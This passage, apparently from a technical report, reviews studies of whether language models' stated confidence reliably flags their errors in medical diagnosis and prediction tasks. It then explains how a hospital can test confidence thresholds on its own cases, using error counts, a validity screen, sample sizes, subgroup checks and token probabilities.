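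In another part of the study, the researchers kept all the original options and added increasingly strong warnings that the case might be incomplete. Average confidence fell by about four points at most between no warning and the strongest one. The warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so lower confidence wasn't warranted, though the researchers interpret the small drop as a failure to take account of uncertainty. The strongest warning did reduce confident errors from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Many of these errors may have been only just above the 80% confidence threshold, so that a slight reduction moved them below it.

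### When evidence is weak or conflicting

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, controlled the evidence in each case and obtained one of the more favourable results. The model read 45 invented descriptions of patients with memory problems and had to choose between probable Alzheimer-type disease and cognitive impairment related to depression. The evidence ranged from strong support for one diagnosis, through an even balance, to strong support for the other. Each description was also either clear, conflicting, or missing something important, such as cognitive test results. Each appeared in three prompt formats, for a total of 135 trials.

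The main model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small one. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, it was right 93.5% of the time and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876. Its confidence varied with the patient's case, averaging 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when the evidence was evenly balanced and information was missing. Its confidence was also about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence, missing or conflicting information, and the prompt format.

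However, the AUROC is based on only seven errors, and five of them came from cases that combined moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease with signs of depression. The model tended to choose depression in these cases. It was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine trials used only three patient descriptions, so this accuracy figure is very rough.

Missing information lowered the confidence scores by about five points, but conflicting information did not lower them measurably. In the nine trials with moderate evidence for depression and missing information, the model was right every time, with an average confidence of 71%. Raising the confidence threshold would tend to send those cases to review before the cases with conflicting information in which the model was mostly wrong.

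Nazzal repeated the test with other models. The AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.786 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.644 for gpt-5-nano. The gpt-5-nano figure is the most reliable because that model made 31 errors, compared with six for GPT-5 and four for gpt-4.1-mini. GPT-5.5 had no AUROC because it made no errors. Its average confidence was only 79%, so a 90% threshold would probably have sent most of its correct answers to review.

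### Predictions from hospital records

In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B tables of real patient data from 300 hospital admissions and asked whether each patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. About half did. They compared Qwen with XGBoost, a conventional prediction program trained on 8,000 other admissions. XGBoost was right for 82.3% of the 300.

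| What the prompt contained | Right | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data | 49.0% | 0.856 | 0.366 |
| Data and the factors XGBoost relied on most | 52.0% | 0.856 | 0.336 |
| Data and four solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 | 0.254 |
| Data, factors and examples | 75.3% | 0.939 | 0.202 |

With only the patient's data, Qwen identified none of the patients who developed kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 86%. Adding examples raised both its accuracy and its confidence. Adding XGBoost's main factors to those examples raised accuracy by another seven points but barely changed confidence, so the ECE improved only because accuracy moved closer to the confidence score. With the examples alone, the score's AUROC was 0.533.

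The researchers then trained a separate program, which they call a cross-model calibrator, to estimate whether Qwen was right about each patient. It used Qwen's stated confidence, XGBoost's confidence, and how much the two models agreed on which factors mattered. With the four-example prompt, it lowered the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080 and raised the AUROC to 0.71. A simpler version reached an ECE of 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.551.

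The calibrator shows that Qwen's stated confidence left out useful information about its errors. A hospital might not benefit from the calibrator, though, because it needs XGBoost, which was already more accurate than Qwen. Where XGBoost was most confident, it was right for 99% of patients and Qwen for 65%, although Qwen's average confidence was 94%. Using a confidence threshold to choose between the two models did no better than using XGBoost alone. These results come from one small model and one prediction task.

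The correct conclusion from a clinical note may be that the diagnosis is still uncertain. According to *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model recognised this uncertainty with an accuracy of 0.057, while models that the researchers trained further for the task reached 0.594 to 0.658. These figures measure whether a model recognised an uncertain diagnosis, not whether it could put a percentage on its own answer. The improvement suggests that poor recognition of uncertainty is partly due to training.

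### A comparison with specialists that concerns patient risk

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive-care specialists in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. The model and the specialists predicted which patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain, using the data available on day 1, by day 3 and by day 5. The study included 216 patients, 201 of whom had a definite outcome.

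The model's risk estimates had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists' estimates. Here the AUROC measures how well the estimates ranked patients by risk, not how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The model gave exact percentages while the specialists chose from four bands, so the researchers also sorted the model's estimates into the same four bands. This lowered its AUROC for day 1 from 0.703 to 0.666, which shows that part of its apparent performance had come from its finer scale. With the bands, the model no longer met the study's standard for being about as good as the specialists on day 1, though it still met it at the later stages.

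The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence in each risk estimate. Its stated confidence averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones. Predictions with a stated confidence of 75% or more were wrong about a quarter of the time, which was less often than the rest. The score therefore contained some information, but far too little to identify predictions that could go unchecked.

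For 20 patients, the researchers repeated the predictions in fresh sessions. The risk estimates were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation for the confidence scores was only 0.53. Scores that vary little between patients tend to produce a low correlation, because small random changes make up a larger share of their variation. Still, a hospital using this confidence score to choose cases for review could select different cases if it ran the model again.

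### Ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases published by the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case included ultrasound images, sometimes other scans, and a few words about the patient. The people who took the quizzes, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%. These are the results for each model's first answer and the confidence stated with it:

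| Model | Right | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.72 (0.61–0.83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.71 (0.60–0.81) |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.60 (0.49–0.70) |

GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence scores ranked their answers by likely correctness usefully, though far from perfectly. Claude's scores were much too high overall, but a higher threshold could correct for this. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its first stated confidence was close to useless for finding its errors.

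With so few cases, chance could have greatly affected the results. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and averaged the confidence scores for the most common answer, Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.66, while GPT-5's fell to 0.66 and Claude's to 0.64. They suspect that GPT-5's and Claude's first scores looked better by chance. For Gemini, sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.79, much better than stated confidence. The researchers also cite an earlier radiology test of GPT-4V, in which accuracy stayed below 50% even for answers with the highest confidence.

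### Patients' questions about their scans

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave models a radiologist's written report and a question that a patient might ask about it, whereas the ultrasound quizzes gave them images to interpret. The study used 200 real reports and 2,000 simulated questions. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, which produced 12,000 answers. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10.

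Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the quality of the answers. Radiologists checked 1,200 of these answers, and the model's judgements matched their final consensus 90.5% of the time, so some of the counts below may be slightly inaccurate.

The models' answers were accurate and complete 98% of the time when explaining terms and 82% of the time when asked how certain a diagnosis was. Their stated confidence hardly reflected the quality of individual answers, with a correlation of at most 0.124. Grok gave 69% of its answers a confidence score of 10, while GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9 and Claude gave 71% a 9.

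Accepting only answers with a confidence of 8 or more would have done almost nothing to improve quality:

| Model | Inaccurate or incomplete, all answers | Inaccurate or incomplete, confidence 8 or more | Serious errors with confidence 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 16.1% | 106 of 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% | 5.9% | 16 of 26 |
| Grok | 5.1% | 5.0% | 7 of 7 |

Of the 146 answers containing clinically significant misinformation, 129 had a confidence of at least 8. Patients read these answers themselves, so there may be no doctor to notice the mistake.

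Claude's confidence scores were more useful than the correlation suggests. The published rates imply that only about 3% of its answers had a confidence below 8, and that those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Reviewing them could have caught more than a third of the serious errors with little work. A quality-control system could use low scores as an extra warning, but it could not treat a high score as clearance, because the other 16 serious errors had scores of 8 or higher.

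### How far exam results carry over to clinical work

Several of these tests included GPT-4o, and its results varied far more with the task than with the research team. Two teams measured its ECE on MedMCQA and got 0.127 and 0.119. Its ECE was 0.468 on ultrasound cases and 0.486 when the right option was missing. It was underconfident on the licensing questions, where it divided 100% among four options. An exam result can therefore be reproducible but still be a poor guide to how far to trust the same model's scores elsewhere.

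Newer models did not consistently give more useful confidence scores on the same task. GPT-5 made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o on complete exam questions, and its confidence scores ranked its ultrasound answers better. Gemini 3 Pro was newer and more accurate than GPT-5 on the ultrasound cases, but its first confidence scores ranked its answers worse. The confidence scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking, the newest model in the comparison with specialists, barely distinguished its right predictions from its wrong ones. Most of the other tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact figures should not be applied to the models on sale in December 2026.

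*Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and Gallo, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three sets of patient scenarios without the answer options that an exam gives. Stated confidence consistently overestimated accuracy. Sampling agreement worked best, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 when the researchers compared the meaning of repeated answers. Nearly all the measures separated right answers from wrong ones better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment. This may be because several treatments can be acceptable for the same patient, which makes a single right answer harder to define.

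*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) studied several ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on clinical questions and found that calibration and discrimination varied with the specialty and the type of question. This supports the general pattern in the Charité results, though the exact threefold spread there is uncertain. A hospital department therefore needs test results for its own kinds of cases.

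Exams also leave out much of the work that leads to a diagnosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test on 29 case descriptions in which models did well at the final diagnosis but poorly at listing other possible diagnoses and keeping them under consideration. A clinician could not tell from a model's high confidence in the final diagnosis that it had dropped an important alternative too early. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that models were overconfident on clinical problems where even strong ones such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had low accuracy. It measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed, so this measure, like stated confidence, can stay high when a model reasons badly.

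Exam questions are still useful for comparing prompts and for spotting a model that gives nearly every answer the same score. They can also show whether confidence reflects medical knowledge when the question is complete and the right answer is among the options, but they are a poor basis for setting a clinical threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE in the Charité test, 0.060, and answered 89% of the questions correctly. On the ultrasound cases, it was right 49% of the time and its ECE was 0.340. A hospital that chose it to read scans because of its exam results would have been using confidence scores that were far too high.

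## Testing a confidence score on your own cases

Because exam results carry over poorly to clinical work, a hospital has to test a model's confidence scores on its own cases before relying on them. It runs the model on past cases whose right answers it knows, counts how often answers with high and low scores were right, and then checks whether those rates hold when the cases change. The arithmetic is simple, but several published tests went wrong before reaching it, when software marked the answers or extracted the scores from the replies.

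### Cases and trusted answers

The test cases should come from the work the software will do, such as every scan from several recent weeks, including those with poor images or incomplete notes. If staff pick cases because the diagnosis was clear, the test will overstate the model's accuracy. Staff should also record each patient's age group and language, and the type of case, so they can check the results for each subgroup later.

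Each case needs an answer that the hospital trusts more than the model's. A second language model can mark answers cheaply, but it may be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models' replies allowed for the missing information. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies; one accepted 52% and the other 70%. Four language models judging the same replies accepted between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four of these models accepted.

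Letting a model grade its own replies was worse. GPT-5.5 judged that 14% of its own replies gave a confident answer despite the gap, while the other three models put the figure at 30%. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains part of the difference.

The two clinicians disagreed with each other on 26% of the replies, so one person's marking isn't a safe standard either. At least two people should mark a sample independently and settle their differences before the hospital counts any disagreement as a model error.

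### Fixing the set-up

Before the test, the builder should record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the threshold, which depends on the harm errors would cause and the work reviews would take. A model's name alone is not enough, because the provider may route requests for it to a different model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) excludes Gemini 3.5 Flash from its results because Google had retired it and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The software should therefore log the version that the provider reports with each reply.

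A builder who wants to choose the threshold from data or recalibrate the scores needs separate cases for that. Sun et al. used 70% of their examples for fitting and calibration and kept 30% for testing. They also reported the highest coverage that any threshold achieved on the test examples within an error budget. They described that figure as an upper limit because a hospital has to choose its threshold without seeing future results.

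### Replies without an answer or a score

Software has to extract the confidence score from the model's reply, and sometimes finds none. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and confidence scores from 33 models on academic multiple-choice questions. For GPT-oss-120B, the software found no readable score in 980 of 1,500 replies and entered 50 for each. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with those placeholder values included and 0.80 on the 518 usable replies.

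Software can also extract the wrong confidence score. DeepSeek-R1's replies include its reasoning, and the extraction program took the first figure labelled "Confidence". On 82 questions, this was a provisional figure that differed from the final one. The provisional figures averaged 82, compared with 87 for the final ones. This had a negligible effect on AUROC, but a five-point shift could matter near a threshold.

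The builder should exclude declined answers and invented scores from the calculations but report how many there were. The remaining replies may not be a fair sample. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, software failed to read 18.8% of replies with right answers and 10.1% of those with wrong ones. In live use, a case without a readable score should go to a person, which adds to the review workload.

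Too many replies without a readable confidence score are a reason to change the prompt before continuing the test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) calculated average confidence only for prompt versions that produced readable scores at least 80% of the time. Readable scores can still be far too high. In the small models the paper tested, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

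### A worked table

Suppose a hospital tests the model on 1,000 cases and it is right on 920 of them. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a review, the hospital should review any answer with a confidence below 95%.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score 95 or higher (accepted) | 782 | 48 |
| Score below 95 (sent for review) | 138 | 32 |

Three figures describe how the score performs at this threshold. An answer is "kept" if its score reaches the threshold and "withdrawn" otherwise.

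| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors kept | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49% to 70% |
| Right answers withdrawn | 138 of 920 | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Contrast | 15% − 40% | −25 points | −36 to −15 points |

The contrast is the share of right answers withdrawn minus the share of errors withdrawn. It should be negative, which means that low scores are more common on errors. A contrast of zero means that low scores are equally common on errors and right answers, and a positive one means that they are more common on right answers. The intervals use Wilson's method for single shares and Newcombe's for the difference, which both work well with small counts. The interval for errors kept is much the wider of the first two because it is based on 80 errors, while the other is based on 920 right answers.

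Like the coarse score in the earlier example, this one is informative, but using it would cost the hospital money. The hospital would review 170 cases and miss 48 errors, for a total cost of 170 + 960 = 1,130, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything. The error rate among accepted answers is 5.8%, and the costs allow at most 5%. The interval is 4.4% to 7.6%, so the true rate could be above or below that limit, and a hospital would need to test more cases before using this threshold.

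### The validity screen

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, turns such a table into a formal check. The idea comes from personality questionnaires, which include scales for spotting people who answer "true" to everything, so that psychologists don't interpret their other results. The November 2026 version of the screen calls a confidence score invalid in any of these cases:

- The model withdraws at least 50% of its right answers, and the lower end of the interval is above 40%.
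- It keeps at least 95% of its errors, and the lower end of the interval is above 90%.
- It withdraws right answers more often than errors, and the whole interval for the contrast is above zero.

A score that reaches none of the three levels is valid if the whole interval for the contrast is below zero. Most other scores are indeterminate. The screen calculates each share only from ten or more answers, so it may return no verdict if there are fewer than ten errors.

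The score in the worked table passes easily, although accepting answers at 95 would lose money. A pass means only that the score separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance at that threshold.

### How many errors the test needs

The number of errors limits what the screen can establish. If a model keeps every one of its *n* errors, the lower end of the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

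which exceeds 90% only when *n* is at least 35. If the model keeps slightly fewer of its errors, the required number rises quickly.

| Share of errors kept | Errors needed | Cases at 92% accuracy | Cases at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | about 440 | about 1,750 |
| 97% | 71 | about 890 | about 3,550 |
| 96% | 97 | about 1,210 | about 4,850 |
| 95% | 139 | about 1,740 | about 6,950 |

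These case numbers produce the required number of errors only on average, so a hospital that collects exactly 440 cases has about an even chance of finding fewer than 35 errors. With about 570 cases, it would have a roughly 95% chance of finding at least 35. A more accurate model needs a larger test, which is a problem because staff are least likely to expect its errors.

Showing that a score works can take fewer errors. Cacioli simulated a model that keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its errors, and its score passed as valid in every simulation with 40 errors. A weaker score, which kept 90% of right answers and 75% of errors, passed in 77% of simulations with 40 errors and 99% with 150.

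A builder who plans to accept answers without review needs to calculate how many accepted answers to check to show that their error rate is low enough. If *n* accepted answers contain no errors, the upper end of the interval for their error rate is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes at least 73 error-free answers. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 380, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,840.

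### What the screen found

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models that had answered 452 two-option questions and then chosen whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen were rated valid, four indeterminate and one invalid: DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 were too few for an invalid rating.

Many of these verdicts were unstable when Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions. Only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. A few hundred cases are enough for a firm answer only when a score is clearly good or clearly useless.

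For scores from 0 to 100, whether a model is judged valid depends heavily on the threshold. On the atlas data, 24 of 33 models were invalid at a threshold of 50, while 28 or 29 were valid at thresholds of 90 to 95. The typical model gave a score of 90 or more to 91% of the questions, so a threshold of 50 accepted nearly all of its errors. At a threshold of 100, most models were invalid again because most of their right answers scored below it. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* had earlier found all seven of its small models invalid, but it also used a threshold of 50, so its result is little evidence of how they would have done at 95.

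The hospital should screen the score at the threshold it intends to use. If it tries many thresholds and reports the one that passes, a useless score may pass by luck. Even a genuine pass can be nearly worthless. Gemma 3 12B was valid at a threshold of 95, but its AUROC was 0.505, barely better than chance.

A model's results also depend on how it reports its confidence, so a hospital can't rely on a test that used a different format from its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did not pass when they chose whether to keep each answer, but they had AUROCs of 0.77 when they gave their confidence as a number. Three Gemma 3 models passed when they made that choice, but had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 when they gave numbers.

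The screen detects an informative score no better than an ordinary correlation test does. Its advantage is that it shows what went wrong, which is useful because a model that keeps everything needs a different remedy from one that withdraws everything. Cacioli also used the data reported in the paper to set several of the screen's rules, so the screen still needs to be tested on new models.

### How the first version went wrong

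Version 1 of the screen reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, meaning that the model stood by its errors and withdrew its right answers. That result came from a set of 72 free-text questions, 71 of which the model declined to answer. The testing software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model kept and would bet on, and the marking program scored it as wrong, so all 71 refusals counted as confident errors.

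On the 452 two-option questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave six wrong answers and withdrew all six. Its choice to keep or withdraw an answer is useless as a filter, because it also withdrew almost every right answer, and those would all go to review. But there is no evidence that it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* reported that only 11% of DeepSeek-R1's most confident answers were right, because of the same mistake. Cacioli has withdrawn the paper. In the corrected analysis, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stays near 98% however many answers one keeps. Keeping the more confident half of Sonnet 4.6's answers raises accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, but doing the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it only from 94.7% to 95.0%.

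The program that marked the free-text questions was also unreliable. It compared strings of characters, so it rejected "H₂O" when the answer key had "H2O". Of 168 answers it marked as errors, 83 were right. The 980 invented scores for GPT-oss-120B were a third case in which Cacioli had treated a value supplied by software as the model's own. The first version of the atlas described the result as a distinct kind of failure.

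Reading the original replies would have exposed all of these problems. In the worked example, that means reading the replies behind 48 confident errors, which would take perhaps an afternoon. Reading them also shows what kind of mistake would get through.

### Ranking, calibration and error at each level of coverage

The screen tests one threshold, but the full set of scores shows how other thresholds would perform. Suppose the model in the example used only the scores 99, 95, 90 and 70.

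| Threshold | Cases accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate (95% interval) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% (1.0% to 3.9%) | 760 |
| 95 | 830 | 48 | 5.8% (4.4% to 7.6%) | 1,130 |
| 90 | 940 | 66 | 7.0% (5.6% to 8.8%) | 1,380 |
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%) | 1,600 |

Graphing these rows gives a risk–coverage curve, which plots coverage against the error rate among accepted answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls this error rate selective risk. A good score keeps the risk low until coverage is high. With stated confidence, the curve usually has only a few steps. Sun et al. found between one and 13 usable levels in 25 combinations of model and dataset.

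The AUROC in this example is 0.71 and the ECE, treating each score as its own group, is 0.03. Neither figure is enough to tell that a threshold of 95 loses money and one of 99 saves 240. The area under the risk–coverage curve has a similar weakness, because it averages over coverage levels the hospital would never choose. These summaries are useful for comparing prompts or models, but the decision to deploy should be based on the row for the threshold in use.

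If the hospital switches from 95 to 99 because of this table, it will have chosen the threshold after seeing the results, so it should confirm the 2% error rate on new cases before relying on it.

A score can also look good just by reflecting how hard each question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated a score that was the same for every answer to a question, and got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score could still be used to send hard cases to a doctor, but it would be useless for choosing between two diagnoses or checking one that a doctor had typed in. A builder who needs the score to compare or check answers should keep the question fixed, swap in a plausible wrong answer, and see whether the score falls.

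### Rare subgroups

A confidence score can work well overall and still fail for one group of patients. In the atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, 0.89 on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, and 0.49 on natural science. Averaged over all 33 models, AUROC was highest on the applied subjects, at 0.75, and lowest on natural science and formal reasoning, at about 0.66.

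That average ordering was stable when Cacioli resampled the questions, but the profiles of individual models were not. Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, and the model's profiles across the six subject areas in the two halves typically had a correlation of only 0.16. Each model had answered up to 250 questions per area and typically made about 20 errors, though in some areas there were as few as two. A builder who looks up a model in the atlas therefore can't assume that its strongest subject will stay its strongest.

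The same problem arises in a hospital. If 5% of patients belong to a subgroup, a test with 1,740 cases includes about 87 of them and, at 92% accuracy, about seven errors. That is too few to estimate the share of errors kept reliably. The hospital can collect extra cases from important subgroups, as long as it weights them back to their normal share when it calculates overall figures. If it can't collect more, seeing no problem in seven errors doesn't justify accepting that subgroup's answers automatically.

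### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A single run over the test cases measures average accuracy but doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer, or the same score, if asked again.

Kelly and colleagues measured this consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four, and those in a group required the same skill but differed in wording, names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on one try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a group, with four tries per question.

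| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The first five are the best of the 18 models tested, and their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so a hospital should not expect the same rates. But a drop this large is still a warning for any application that will handle the same kind of case many times.

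Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a run can expose only the second kind. Failing one question was a weak predictor of failing similar ones. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four similar ones, it usually failed only one. A correct answer on one test case therefore gives limited assurance that the model will be right about the next patient with a similar problem.

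Kelly and colleagues looked for hedging in wrong answers but did not ask for confidence scores. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often right answers contained hedges, so the figures do not show whether hedging is a useful warning of a wrong answer.

The builder can take a few hundred test cases, run each several times in its original form and in two or three rewordings, and count how many cross the threshold in some runs but not in others. If a doctor's wording often determines whether a case gets reviewed, the threshold is too close to a cluster of scores. When calculating intervals, the builder should count all versions of a case as one, because their errors are related.

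### Removing facts

Missing information should lower a model's confidence if it makes the answer less likely to be right. *MedClarify* (2026) sorted the contents of patient cases into symptoms, social history, medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, then removed one category at a time, and diagnostic accuracy fell. A hospital can do the same with its own cases and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall in confidence. If removing test results lowers accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only two, a confidence threshold offers little protection when those results are missing.

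Someone with clinical knowledge has to check the edited cases. Afrasyab reviewed 33 of the shortened conversations and found that 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered properly, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks. A model may detect a cut-off word but fail to detect that a blood test is missing.

The same study shows that an edit can give badly misleading results if no one checks whether it made the questions unanswerable. Afrasyab removed the patient description from 100 exam questions and added an option saying that there was not enough information. The four models still chose a definite answer 10% to 20% of the time. On a different set of questions, they did so 86% to 92% of the time, but those questions were short and often answerable without the removed part.

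Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested a different risk by removing the right option from a list. This check belongs in the test if the application makes the model choose from a fixed list of diagnoses.

### Other languages

Testing a confidence score in another language takes more than translating the test cases. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) translated trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, a major Indian language, and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence after each answer. The ECE rose by at most 0.045 and sometimes fell slightly.

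The models did worse on 201 new questions that Marathi speakers had written about local events. Claude's ECE rose from 0.077 on the English trivia questions to 0.255, and its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.62. GPT-5.4's ECE rose from 0.194 to 0.287, and its AUROC was poor on both sets, at 0.61 and 0.58. The two sets also differed in other ways, so Kale cannot attribute the whole change to the local content.

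A hospital that serves Marathi speakers should test the confidence score on real notes and questions from those patients, with the local names for medicines, foods and places. A translated exam could give good results but miss the cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### When to repeat the test

A new model version needs a new test even if it is more accurate. In the atlas, Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the errors that Gemma 3 27B had made with a confidence of 70 or more. But it also gave wrong answers, with an average confidence of 91, to 32 questions that the older model had got right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the errors that Opus 4.1 had made with a confidence of 70 or more, but the average confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81. Running the old and new versions on the same cases and listing each version's errors above the threshold would reveal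 both patterns, which are not visible in accuracy figures alone.

Some change between two runs is normal. Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months with the same prompt and settings. On 98.5% of the 598 questions common to both runs, the model was either right both times or wrong both times. But the correlation between its confidence scores in the two runs was 0.71, and its AUROC moved from 0.70 to 0.76. A hospital that repeats its first test once without changing anything will know how much variation to expect and can judge whether a later difference is larger.

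The confidence score also needs a new test whenever the prompt changes, even if the change seems unrelated to confidence. One reason is that Ghosh and colleagues found a weak correlation between numerical and labelled confidence in small models. New software for reading the scores needs at least a check against the raw replies.

A change in the patients is the hardest to notice, because nothing in the software changes. Suppose the hospital in the worked example starts to receive more difficult referrals and the model's error rate rises from 8% to 20%, while the score works as well as before, keeping 60% of errors and withdrawing 15% of right answers. Of every 1,000 cases, the software now accepts 680 right answers and 120 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers rises from 5.8% to 15%, although the threshold, the model and the contrast of −25 points have not changed. A hospital can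 catch this only by continuing to check a random sample of the answers it accepts.

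## Other signals of reliability and how they compare

If a model's stated confidence fails the local test, the hospital can correct the scores, replace them with another signal, or check answers against something outside the model, instead of going back to reviewing every scan. Each option needs something a hospital may lack, such as token probabilities, access to the model's internals, money for extra model calls, or a large set of marked cases. Signals from the same model may also miss the same errors.

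### Token probability

When a model picks one of five lettered options, it assigns a probability to each letter. Software can read the chosen letter's probability from the same call that produced the answer, so this signal requires almost no extra computation if the provider releases the probabilities.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared it with stated confidence on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Nine models from 2024 or earlier gave a letter and a score from 0 to 100, without reasoning first. Token probability ranked the answers better for every model. These are the results for five of them, with each threshold set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones:

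| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above threshold, stated confidence | Right above threshold, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 84% | 94% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 61% | 73% |

For GPT-4o, these figures imply that the token probability threshold accepted about 72% of answers and the stated confidence threshold about 62%, so token probability accepted more answers with fewer errors. The researchers picked the thresholds on the same questions, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse. GPT-4o's best threshold also rounds to 100%, so software would need several decimal places to apply it. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and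 0.59 for a small Llama model.

Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither service provided token probabilities at the time. Availability changes, so a builder should check whether the exact model version provides them.

Token probability is harder to define for longer answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives longer answers lower scores, a bias that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also notes. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.36. Averaging removes this bias but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the digit that gives the drug dose has 0.40, the geometric mean is still 0.98.

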